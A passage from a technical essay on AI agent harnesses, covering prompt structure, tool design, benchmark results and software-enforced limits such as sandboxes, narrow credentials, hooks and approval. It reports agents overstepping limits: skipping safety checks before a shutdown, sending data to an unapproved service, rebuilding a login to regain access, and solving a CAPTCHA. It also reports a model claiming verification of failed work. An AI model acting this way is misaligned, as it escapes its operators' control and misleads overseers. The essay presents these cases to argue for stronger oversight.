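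Alfred and Bob designed that task to break the limit, so they also give results for the other seven tasks alone. On those, the minimal harness was 13% to 17% cheaper and 17% to 22% faster, with the same pass rate.

Alfred and Bob did not reproduce the reversal with weaker models, since Haiku 5.5 also did better with less structure. But Haiku passed all 14 of its ordinary runs in the prescriptive harness and all 14 in the minimal one, so there were no failures for extra structure to prevent. They suspect that the tasks were too easy. Their test provides almost no evidence on whether a small model needs more structure on hard work.

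A designer could also have fixed the problem by raising the limit to 60 seconds. The minimal harness had a preset ceiling too, of 300 seconds, which a six-minute build would have exceeded. A preset causes harm only when a task falls outside the range its author planned for, and this happens less often when the range is wide and the model can adjust the setting.

The shop's migration could easily take ten minutes to fill in delivery dates for every order on staging. A harness that stopped the command after two minutes would leave the migration half applied, just as the dropped connection did.

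### One general tool or many specialised ones

Staff at Vercel, a web hosting company, use an agent called d0 that answers questions about company data by writing database queries in SQL. According to Qu, in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, the company spent months on specialised tools, prompts and context management, but the result was slow, fragile and in constant need of maintenance. Vercel then removed most of this and let the model run bash commands in a shell instead.

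The new version of d0 searches the files in which Vercel defines its data, using ordinary commands for listing folders and finding text. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) reports that the success rate rose from 80% to 100%, while the agent ran 3.5 times as fast and used 37% fewer tokens. These figures have circulated widely, usually without the size of the test. *Why AI Agent Reliability Depends More on the Harness Than the Model* reports that the test had five queries, so the agent improved from four correct answers to five. Accounts disagree on whether d0 had 15 or 18 tools before the change.

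The reasons for the change are more persuasive than the test. Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* explains that a custom tool depends on a guess about what information the model will need, and that the guess is often wrong. Models are also trained on enormous amounts of code, so they can already move around folders and search files. Vercel made the same change to an agent that summarises sales calls, and the cost fell from about $1.00 to $0.25 a call.

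d0 had previously relied on a separate function for each business metric, so every new metric meant another function. Vercel now lets the agent query the company's data warehouse directly, but only through a read-only connection. The company removed the tools that told the agent how to look something up, and kept a limit on what it could change. It also kept the files that explain what the data mean. An agent with a shell and no such files would have to guess which of several date columns counts as the date of a sale.

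A later test by Vercel and Braintrust, which makes software for evaluating AI systems, complicates the case for a single tool. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* compared agents that used SQL with agents that used bash. For clearly structured data, SQL was more direct and used fewer tokens. Combining several tables takes one statement in SQL but a chain of commands in a shell, any of which can go wrong. Bash was better for exploring files and checking results. The bash agent's checks also helped expose faults in the test, and the two companies corrected five expected answers that were wrong or ambiguous.

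The shop could reasonably give its agent a shell for most of the work and a separate tool for SQL queries. A specialised tool is worth adding when the job already has its own precise language, or when a fiddly operation has to happen the same way every time. One such operation is testing a migration on a copy of the order data, which the shop has a script for. A tool that only reads a file adds little, because `cat` already does that.

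Each extra tool adds a definition that takes up room in the context and gives the model another option to consider at every step. Wang found that models proficient in bash worked well with bash alone and cost much less to run that way, especially on command-line tasks. Predefined tools helped less proficient models.

### Parameters that replace usage examples

The example calls that designers often add to explain a tool can narrow what an agent tries, as with the skill whose example lacked a model setting. A well-designed set of parameters can give the same guidance without favouring any particular call. The model receives each parameter's name, type and accepted values, and can combine the parameters to suit the task.

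Suppose the shop turns its migration script into a tool named `check_migration`. In a poor version, the tool accepts one piece of free text, `options`, and the prompt shows three sample calls, all of which test a migration on an empty database. An agent will probably write a fourth call much like those three. A better version has four parameters:

| Parameter | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| `file` | Path of the migration to test |
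| `start_from` | `empty`, `latest_backup` or `copy_of_staging` |
| `report` | `changed_rows`, `missing_values` or `both` |
| `time_limit_seconds` | Any whole number |

The agent learns from the second parameter that a migration can behave differently depending on what is already in the database, which the checklist doesn't mention. In the interrupted migration, an agent that chose `copy_of_staging` would have got the error about the existing column before it touched staging itself. If it then worked around the error and asked for `missing_values`, it would have learned that two-thirds of the orders still had no delivery date. The tool doesn't require either choice, so the agent can pick `empty` for a routine change.

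The tool's output deserves the same care. After the error message "Migration failed", the agent has to find the cause, while "column `delivery_date` already exists and is empty in 66% of rows" almost describes the fix. The agent sees a specific error message only when it is useful, unlike a warning in a context file.

Lists of accepted values also let the harness reject a mistake before anything runs. If the agent passes `production` as a starting point, the call fails and the error can list the permitted values. But a parameter's name and type can't convey the syntax of a filter language that only the shop uses, and a short example is still the quickest way to explain it. A tool with thirty parameters gives the agent as much to read as a manual would, and the shop would do better to split the tool or let the agent write a script.

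### What the benchmarks leave out

The comparisons between Freehand and its rivals measure tasks passed, money and time. Nobody is there to approve a plan during a benchmark, so a harness gains nothing by asking. The first-party harnesses include a lot of code and instructions for working with people, so some of the extra cost of Codex and Claude Code may come from features the benchmarks don't score. Freehand has neither a sandbox nor an approval prompt, as VibeTested's *Freehand (Microsoft)* (2026) points out, and its commands run with all the permissions of the user who started it.

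Letting an agent edit its own history makes it harder to find out later what went wrong. If the agent deletes the output of a failed command to save space, the failure also disappears from the transcript, and an engineer reading it can't see what was there. A team that uses this design should have the harness also write a complete log to a place the agent can't access. The log uses no tokens because the model never reads it.

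A general tool also makes an agent harder to supervise while it works. The engineer on call can understand a call to `check_migration` at a glance. The same operation in a shell might be forty lines of script, which take far longer to review. The agent may also write a different script each time, so the engineer can't learn what a normal one looks like. This is a good reason to keep specialised tools for a few consequential operations, even if the model would do just as well without them.

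The shop could therefore start from something close to Freehand and add only what its situation requires. The prompt would state the goal of the change, describe the three databases and include facts the agent can't discover by looking, such as the hours when a lock on the orders table would stop sales. The agent would have a shell, a tool for SQL queries, `check_migration` and a meter. It would need the engineer's approval only for the production database, and it could choose the order in which it reads, tests and backs up.

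## How much structure suits which model

The shop's engineer wrote the checklist for a model that skipped tests and lost its place in long tasks. A newer model may do neither, so the same ten steps could help one model and hold back another. Freehand outperformed first-party harnesses but trailed them with lower-tier models, which suggests as much.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose an instruction raises an agent's pass rate by g points on tasks it fits and lowers it by h points on the rest. If it fits a share p of the tasks, its average effect is

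pg − (1 − p)h

This is positive only when p is greater than h / (g + h).

Suppose the shop's rule against editing old migrations raises the older model's pass rate by 10 points on database changes where it fits and lowers it by 30 where it doesn't, as in the interrupted migration. The rule then helps overall only if it fits more than 75% of changes. The newer, stronger model rarely edits an old migration without good reason, so suppose the rule adds only 2 points where it fits and still subtracts 30 where it doesn't. For that model, the rule has to fit more than about 94% of changes to help. If it fits 80%, it raises the older model's pass rate by 2 points on average and lowers the newer model's by 4.4.

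The threshold depends only on the ratio of g to h, so this result relies heavily on h staying at 30. If h fell to 6 while g fell to 2, the threshold would be 75% again. A stronger model might notice that a rule doesn't fit and depart from it, which would lower h. Or it might follow the rule more faithfully, as recent agents did with outdated conventions in Xu and Wu's experiment, which would keep h high or raise it.

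The calculation also assumes that an instruction does no harm just by being present. If its presence lowers performance by c points on every task, for example by distracting the model, the threshold becomes (h + c) / (g + h). If g is no larger than c, the instruction never produces a net gain. The calculation counts every failure equally, so it is unsuitable for judging a rule that prevents a rare disaster.

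A very weak model may be unable to follow the instruction, which also makes g small. The weakest model in SkillsBench gained only 4.1 points from skills that gave the average model 16.6. So the calculation implies that stronger models need less structure only when we compare models that can use the structure, and only if h doesn't shrink along with g.

### Six models under three prompts

Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested whether models need steadily less structure as they get stronger. Cho ran each of six models once with every combination of three prompts and 24 small tasks, for a total of 432 runs. The tasks included returning a setting from a file as JSON (a structured data format), repairing a malformed file and fixing a bug.

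The light prompt contained a role and the task. The balanced prompt added four steps (plan, execute, check, respond) and a list of allowed files. The strict prompt had six stages, explicit success criteria and a description of how to verify the result. The table gives the number of tasks each model passed.

| Model | Tier in the study | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Frontier, proprietary | 23 | 14 | 16 |
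| Qwen3.5-122B | Frontier, reasoning | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Strong open-weight | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| Gemma4:e2B | Constrained | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | Constrained | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5:2B | Constrained | 0 | 14 | 1 |

Cho rejects a steady relation between a model's tier and how much structure suits it, because the two models labelled "frontier" responded in opposite ways. Gemini did much worse with more structure. Qwen3.5-122B did best with the strict prompt and also answered faster, averaging 23 seconds compared with 35 under the light prompt. The three small models each showed yet another pattern.

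Some of this evidence is thin. Qwen3.5-122B passed only one more task under the strict prompt than under the light one. Cho noticed the split between chat models and reasoning models only after seeing the results, and the top tier has only one model of each type. Gemini's loss is larger, but all 18 of its failures under the longer prompts were replies in the wrong format, and it still passed every file-editing and repair task. Cho suspects that the long list of stages led the model to describe its work when the task required only JSON, and suggests that software could extract the JSON from such replies.

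Cho assigned the tiers by size and hosting, not by performance. The pattern is more regular when the models are ordered by their results under the light prompt. Four models passed at least 21 of 24 tasks with almost no guidance, and longer prompts helped them pass at most one more. Qwen3.5:2B failed every task without guidance and passed 14 with a moderate amount. No prompt helped LLaMA 3.2 much. This roughly matches the break-even calculation, since g is small both for models that already succeed and for those that can't follow the instructions. The experiment is therefore good evidence against choosing a prompt by model size, but weaker evidence against choosing it by what the model can do unaided.

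None of the six is a current frontier model, and none had tools. The prompt contained all twelve files, and a program applied the changes each model wrote in its reply. Agents that work in a loop may respond differently.

### Gains for weaker and stronger models

Comparing models from the same family removes some of the differences that complicate Cho's results. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 on 731 coding tasks, once in Codex and once in a harness that offers only a command line.

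In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) had Codex build a small web service ten times with extra support and ten times without it. The support was the service's formal specification, examples, and tests the agent could run as it worked. Jain then used a separate set of 178 tests to decide whether to accept each result.

*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a plain harness, mini-SWE-agent with a single shell tool, and a fuller one built by an automated process. That process analyzed recurring failures on training tasks, then added tools, skills, memory and code to block bad actions. The tests covered spreadsheets, a set of simulated apps, and predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions.

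| Experiment | Model | Plain harness | Fuller harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | +4.2 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | +12.4 |
| | GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | +14.7 |
| Jain | GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 30% | 100% | +70 |
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 81.5% | +5.1 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 74.7% | +14.0 |
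| | Qwen3.5-9B | 23.3% | 41.7% | +18.4 |

In all three experiments, the weaker the model was in the plain harness, the more it gained. In Jain's experiment, Luna with the support was just as reliable as Sol without it and cost a third less, at $0.27 a run compared with $0.41. Giving Sol the same support raised its cost to $2.68 a run without any improvement that showed up in the tests.

Sol already passed every run, though, so it had no room to improve, and it might have gained too on a harder service. Ye and colleagues' averages also combine tasks with very different results. On the simulated apps, the fuller harness raised DeepSeek's score by 16 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 1.8, which is one scenario in 56. On the chemistry task, however, it raised Sol's score by 16 points. A strong model can still need a lot of help in a specialised field, just as agents in SkillsBench needed information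 about how investment filings are laid out.

Ye and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to work without the fuller harness's guidance. A second agent read that guidance and reviewed each action Qwen proposed, replacing faulty ones before they ran. The researchers trained Qwen on these corrected runs and tested it in the plain harness. It scored 44.3%, slightly more than it had with the fuller harness, and used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task. If developers trained new models on similar runs, those models would already do what the old instructions required, so the instructions would have a much smaller g.

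### Ramp's comparison of thirteen models

micjm looked for the same pattern across developers. The data came from Ramp, a finance-software company that had run models on coding tasks both in their own harness and in a generic one with only a shell. The table shows the three models that lost most in the generic harness and the three that lost least or gained. The index is Artificial Analysis's measure of general ability.

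| Model | Index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Among the 13 models, those with higher index scores tended to lose fewer points (p = 0.051), but the index explained only 30% of the variation. Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. micjm also spotted the pattern in Ramp's chart before testing it on the same numbers, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

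A model's developer may matter as well as its ability. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, which describes a harness called Simple Strands Agent, reports that GPT models work best when they can edit files through a command named `apply_patch`. A harness with only a shell may lack that command, which could explain why two of Ramp's three largest losses came from OpenAI models, and why every GPT model CAIS tested did worse with only a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the same bare harness, more than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported for it. But a difference between developers can't explain why the smaller GPT-5.4 models lost more than the large one.

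Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* found that models in Claude Code and Codex explored, searched and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much as in a generic harness, and scored noticeably higher. So Ramp's finding of near-zero loss for the best models doesn't hold on every set of tasks.

### Which models moved by 20 points or more

Benchmarks that run one model in many harnesses often report much larger effects than Ramp's. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, and seven of those models in the same harnesses on 26 tasks involving images or other media. *Fryday #8* (Korolev, 2026) collects cases from other coding benchmarks. The table lists the largest gaps from both.

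| Model | Tasks | Worst harness | Best harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Claw-SWE-Bench | 19.1 | 73.4 | 54.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Harness-Bench, media | 28.1 | 72.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Harness-Bench, general | 25.9 | 65.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Harness-Bench, media | 31.6 | 69.0 | 37.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | SWE-bench Pro | 23.2 | 52.4 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Harness-Bench, media | 36.5 | 64.4 | 27.9 |
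| Gemma 4 26B | SWE-bench Pro | 15.2 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

These are open-weight or low-cost models. On the general tasks in Harness-Bench, the other nine models' scores varied by only 5.0 to 9.5 points, and models with higher average scores varied less (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score on the general tasks, was the only one of seven models whose score varied by less than 20 points on the media tasks. The media results are noisy because there are few tasks.

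Many of these gaps seem to measure whether the model and the harness work together at all, so a large gap doesn't show that a model needs more structure. GLM-5.1's score rose from 19.1 to 73.4 when a full adapter for coding tasks replaced a minimal one in the OpenClaw harness. Yao and colleagues traced Qwen's poor results in some harnesses to choosing the wrong tools and failing to finish the work after regaining access. Neither problem has much to do with how many steps the prompt prescribes.

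Mid-range models don't always depend heavily on the harness either. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, although tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* tested Kimi K3 in 12 configurations, with pass rates from 50.0% to 66.7%. Each configuration had 30 runs, so the gap between the best and worst is five tasks and could easily be luck. The best result came from Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models, while Kimi's own harness reached 56.7%.

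### Two frontier models with opposite needs

Claude Opus 5 is the clearest exception among frontier models. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks, and also ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. They left each harness close to its default settings and added no skills or custom prompts. The table gives pass rates on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

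| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Developer's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | Not tested |

Claude scored 27 points higher in OpenHands, its best harness, than in Pi, its worst. GPT-6 Astra did best in Pi and worst in OpenHands. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest model on these tasks, varied least because it failed nearly every task in every harness. This contradicts the pattern in Harness-Bench, and the number of tools doesn't explain it. Pi has four tools, OpenHands five, openJiuwen seven and DeepSeek Harness 26. Each result comes from one run per task, but a 27-point gap is 17 of the 63 tasks, more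 than luck would usually produce.

The best harness also changed with the task. Claude did best with Claude Code on the other two benchmarks, which covered general terminal work and professional workflows. Only Kimi did best with the same harness, openJiuwen, on all three. The task also mattered in Arjmandi's earlier comparison. Claude Opus 4.8's averages were nearly equal, but its developer's harness trailed by 9.0 points on 61 repository tasks and led by 23.7 points on 19 programming-contest tasks, though Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results.

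To find out why, Li, Zhou and colleagues read matched runs of the same model on the same task. They examined 192 points where something had gone wrong and the agent could have responded. In 180 of them, the model started the response without a prompt from the harness. The usual difference between success and failure was whether the harness had returned the error in a form the model could use.

In one task, Kimi had to move a text box in an image. It wrote a script for the image editor GIMP that never told the program to quit, so the command hung. Pi's shell has no default time limit and Kimi hadn't set one, so the agent waited until the 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but there the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi identified the missing quit command, checked the image that GIMP had already written, and passed.

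GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its shell commands in Pi, so the missing default probably did it less harm. Alfred and Bob's 20-second limit caused the opposite problem because it was too short for a slow build. A default limit that the model can raise avoids both problems. Kimi also sometimes repeated an edit request without the text to insert. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, and 48 of Kimi's runs ended this way. In one of them, Kimi had already designed a solution that passed in two other harnesses.

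openJiuwen's written reminders mattered less than its error handling. Before Kimi finished a task, the harness usually asked it to check every requirement again. The reminder appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks but decided the outcome in none of the matched runs that the researchers read. Kimi failed 45 of the tasks, and in 35 of those it still ended with a report that it had verified everything. A general instruction to double-check may therefore have a g close to zero even for a model that makes many mistakes.

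Another openJiuwen reminder changed how GPT-6 Astra, a strong model, handled a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. The model first asked the user to complete it. In two other harnesses, the run ended there and failed. openJiuwen twice reminded the model to continue working, and it installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and finished the task. The benchmark counts this as a success, but many companies would have wanted the agent to stop.

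A model's particular habits seem to be the best predictor of what it needs, and its overall strength only partly reveals them. A designer can learn those habits by reading a few dozen failed runs. *Self-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. Each model examined its own failures, proposed small changes to a minimal harness, and kept those that passed a regression test. Pass rates on held-out tasks rose from 40.5% to 61.9% for MiniMax M2.5, from 23.8% to 38.1% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 42.9% to 57.1% for GLM-5. The weakest and strongest models both gained about 14 points, so the size of the gain didn't follow strength among these three similar models.

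### Shorter prompts for stronger models

Anthropic gives its models different amounts of instruction in Claude Code. Product Compass captured the system prompts and found that the one for Claude Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature turned off. Fable 5 also gets the shorter prompt. The smaller Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still get 2,094 words, including rules against adding abstractions, error handling and comments.

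Anthropic reports removing more than 80% of the prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5 "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The deleted text therefore had a net effect close to zero on those tests. That is enough reason to delete it, since it used tokens on every request, but it doesn't show that the text was harmful. The longer prompt for Haiku 4.5 suggests that Anthropic believes its smaller models need more instructions. Confirming this would require running them on the short prompt.

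Anthropic's staff claim that examples in a system prompt harm the newer models. According to Willison, who interviewed the Claude Code team, including them is no longer good practice for Fable 5 or even Opus 4.8. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic's Tariq Shihipar says that examples constrain the new model because "it's actually more imaginative than the examples we give it". If Shihipar is right, h can grow as models improve, because the example displaces a better idea. The break-even share would then rise even faster than in the calculation with h fixed at 30.

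### One harness for several models

Many teams use an expensive model for difficult work and a cheap one for the rest. Maintaining a separate harness for each often brings little benefit. Yao and colleagues compared choosing the best harness for each of ten models with using one harness for all of them. Choosing separately raised the share of new tasks completed in full by about 2.6 percentage points and barely changed the average score.

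The shared harness has to work reasonably well with every model. On the general tasks, every model scored within 2.6 points of its best harness when it used OpenCode, while Qwen scored 39.2 points below its best harness when it used Goose. On the media tasks, every harness was at least 18 points behind the best one for some model, so a team that works with images or video has more reason to test each pairing of model and harness.

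*Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* describes how Simple Strands Agent uses one core for every model and varies small parts of the prompt and tools by model family. Claude models sometimes reasoned for too long without checking anything, and a target such as "make 50+ tool calls" got them to use their tools. Gemini and Grok took the target literally and made empty calls to reach it, so they get a vaguer request to use tools as much as possible. Grok-4.20 confused the functions of a combined tool for viewing and editing files, and did better with two separate tools. Because these adjustments depend on the habits of each family, a single setting for "strong" or "weak" models would not provide them.

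The shop could divide its harness in the same way. Every model would get the same goal, facts, tools and limits, and the ordered steps would go in a separate file that loads only for the older model. The harness should decide whether to load that file based on which model actually answers, because products sometimes switch models automatically. Claude Fable 5, for instance, passes about 5% of sessions to Opus 4.8, according to Product Compass.

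Suppose the older model handles 30% of the shop's database changes and the newer one 70%. The rule against editing old migrations fits 80% of changes, so by the break-even numbers it raises the older model's pass rate by 2 points and lowers the newer model's by 4.4. Giving the rule to both models lowers the shop's average pass rate by about 2.5 points. Putting it in the separate file, which only the older model gets, raises the average by 0.6 points.

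Sometimes the shop can't separate them, for example when colleagues with different agents all use the same `AGENTS.md` file. The average g across both models is then 4.4, and an instruction has to fit more than 87% of changes to be worth including. A specific error message is easier to share between models, because a model that avoids the mistake never receives it.

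## Enforcing limits in software rather than in instructions

The shop can't use the break-even calculation to decide how to handle a mistake it could never undo. Suppose an agent obeys a written ban 99.9% of the time and has 1,000 occasions a year to break it. If the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Compliance of 99.9% would be excellent for a rule about code comments, but it isn't good enough for a ban on changing the order database.

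Some models do far worse. In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a user wants a support agent to change the room in a $1,450 hotel booking, which company policy forbids without a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts.

### Limits that shouldn't depend on obedience

The case for enforcing limits in software is clearest for irreversible and disruptive actions. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates incidents in live cloud systems. Its instructions required five safety checks before it shut down a virtual machine. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. Based on its memory of a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, the agent went ahead with the shutdown.

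Access to private data is similar, because nobody can take data back once it has left the system. The same agent once had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found on the public internet. No attacker was involved and the image was only a test, but the agent could have done the same with a customer's data.

Software is well suited to enforcing spending limits because the task is just counting, and an agent stuck in a loop is a poor judge of when to stop. Legally required steps also need enforcement in software because an agent can skip one and still produce the right result, so checking the result won't reveal the omission.

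A limit is worth enforcing in software when a single violation does serious harm and a program can detect it. A misleading promise to a customer does serious harm, but a program can't detect one, so a model or a person still has to judge each case.

### Isolated environments

A sandbox restricts what an agent's commands can reach, whichever commands it runs. Microsoft originally ran its agent's commands on the same machine as the harness. When the agent's GitHub access token expired during a test, the agent read the harness's source code and rebuilt the login procedure. It then got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens. Microsoft now gives each agent a small virtual machine and keeps the harness outside it. The virtual machine can connect only to addresses on an approved list, so an attempt to send a screenshot to an unlisted service fails.

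Sandboxing adds little delay to an agent's commands. In the desktop harness on which *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) is mainly based, the sandbox added tens of milliseconds to each command. The bigger problem is that sandboxing can break ordinary work. A sandbox that blocks everything not on an approved list can break database connections, and a tool that starts its own sandbox fails when run inside another one. Someone also has to add each new package source or website to the list.

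Freehand has no sandbox or approval prompt and leaves isolation to its users. Its documentation recommends a container or virtual machine for untrusted code, according to VibeTested. This advice fits Freehand's design, since isolating the whole harness doesn't restrict how the model works inside it. Microsoft (2026) recommends both isolation and explicit approval before local shell commands run in Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers.

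### Narrow credentials

An agent with a read-only database login can't use that login to delete an order, whichever tool or script it tries. Microsoft goes further and keeps real credentials out of the sandbox. A command such as `git push` receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox exchanges it for a short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation.

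This protects the agent's own credentials but not secrets in the data it reads. During one investigation, Microsoft's agent found a customer's credential in a code repository. It copied the credential into its report and into its own memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is now testing a filter that removes recognised secrets from tool output before the model receives it.

Hiding secrets from an agent can easily hide files it needs as well. Joshi describes a change that hid credential files by name as well as by location. Security reviewers approved it after measuring only what it blocked, but ordinary projects also keep settings in files with those names. An agent working in a subfolder could no longer read its project's settings, and some projects lost theirs entirely. Joshi recommends running a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every security change, which would reveal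 overly strict limits in any of these mechanisms.

### Permission rules and spending caps

Microsoft currently lets its agent read freely, requires approval for every change and blocks deletions. Rules like these are easy to implement and inspect, but they are coarse. Restarting a disposable test machine takes the same command as restarting a critical server, so a rule strict enough for the server also delays work on the test machine.

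The order of the rules matters too. In Joshi's catalogue, refusals come first, so no later permission can cancel them. Permissions in a project's own files count only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. Otherwise, anyone who could edit the repository could widen the agent's rights. Enforcement code can have bugs too. When Joshi checked the harness against the catalogue's 30 items, it failed 14, including the rule that refusals come first.

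A spending cap is a permission rule that keeps a running total. To be accurate, the total has to include failed requests and the work of helper agents, and a job shouldn't start if a model's price is missing. A cap can also stop a job at a bad moment, such as when the shop's migration has filled in only a third of the delivery dates. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) shows one way to limit the damage. Each agent has an hour, a million tokens and 200 messages, and is told to produce a valid answer early and keep it valid. An agent that runs out of budget loses only the improvements it hadn't yet made.

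### Hooks that check a call

A hook can examine the details of a call, but it has to interpret them correctly. Joshi describes a checker that approved certain shell commands as harmless, although the shell would have interpreted them differently. Joshi recommends that a checker approve a command only if it can account for every character, but interpret commands broadly when deciding what to refuse. As a result, a person has to approve unusual but harmless commands.

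Hooks can also block too much legitimate work. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared several guards on simulated airline customer service. In some tasks, the customer wanted a change that the airline's policy forbids. In others, the policy allowed the change if the agent followed the rules. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 succeeded.

| Guard | Tasks with a forbidden change | Tasks with a permitted change |
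|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard: fixed code checks each call | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard: a model checks each change | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide: a model tracks the whole procedure | 97.9% | 58.7% |

ToolGuard's fixed code prevented more forbidden changes but halved the agent's success on permitted ones. The agent completed 19.2% of permitted changes in all four attempts with or without ToolGuard, which suggests that the code mostly caused failures on tasks where the agent was already unreliable. The guards that use a model avoided this loss, but they depend on the model's judgement and cost more. PolicyGuide adds about $0.40 to each conversation.

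### Human approval

A person can consider circumstances that no rule mentions, so human approval suits actions that are rare, consequential and hard to classify. It works badly as a general safeguard. Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, and Microsoft points out that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time.

The model writes part of each approval request and can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command, so Joshi has the harness show its own reason for asking above the agent's. During overnight jobs, a request could wait until morning, so the harness should refuse the action at once and tell the agent that nobody is available. This means an overnight job can't finish any work that needs a person's decision.

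Microsoft is developing a guard that would require human approval only for riskier actions. A separate program rates each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current. A low-risk action would run without approval, while a shutdown with two of its five checks missing would need a person's approval. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

### Tests before acceptance

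A harness can also reject work until it passes a check, so that an agent can't end a task just by reporting success. In the science benchmark, a program checks the structure of every submission, but not whether the answer is true, and returns any faults to the model. Huxiu's *Skill 不够了，Agent 需要拼“生产系统”* (2026) ("Skills are no longer enough: agents need a 'production system'") suggests gates for a database migration much like the shop's. The agent can't go on to the next step without a record of a backup, and it can't commit its work if its tests fail.

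Such gates take time to run, and a faulty gate can block correct work. If the shop's full test suite fails because of a bug in the payment page, an agent that has written a correct migration can't get it accepted. It may then use up its budget on the payment page, or weaken the test. The agent therefore needs a way to report that something outside its task is blocking it.

### When the procedure is the requirement

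In regulated work, a step may be required even if it never changes the result. For example, if a customer reports a payment error by phone and the bank wants written confirmation, a US regulation requires the bank to say so during the call and give an address for sending it. An agent that files the dispute correctly but omits this notice has broken the rule, even though the bank's records look the same either way.

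*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents reach the right outcome and also follow the required process. Seven models were given 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but did so while following the required process in only 13.8%. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs had the right outcome but only 5.7% also followed the process. The best model, GLM-5.1, did both in 21.7% of its runs.

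One missed requirement fails the whole run, and a language model does much of the grading. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 95% of the failing grades but only 70% of the passing ones. The failures are therefore mostly real, but the researchers had used those same runs to develop the grader. None of the seven models is a current frontier model.

In CXBench, the agent drafts a business action, such as a dispute, and the harness submits it only after the customer has confirmed the details. With this control, GPT-5.4 passed both tests in 20.8% of runs, compared with 0.8% when the agent could submit directly. Most of that gap comes from the scoring, because the rules ban the agent from submitting directly. When the checks on submission are left out of the scoring, the figures are 20.8% and 18.3%, a difference well within chance. The control enforced the confirmation step but made no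 measurable difference to the other requirements, such as notices and limits on promises.

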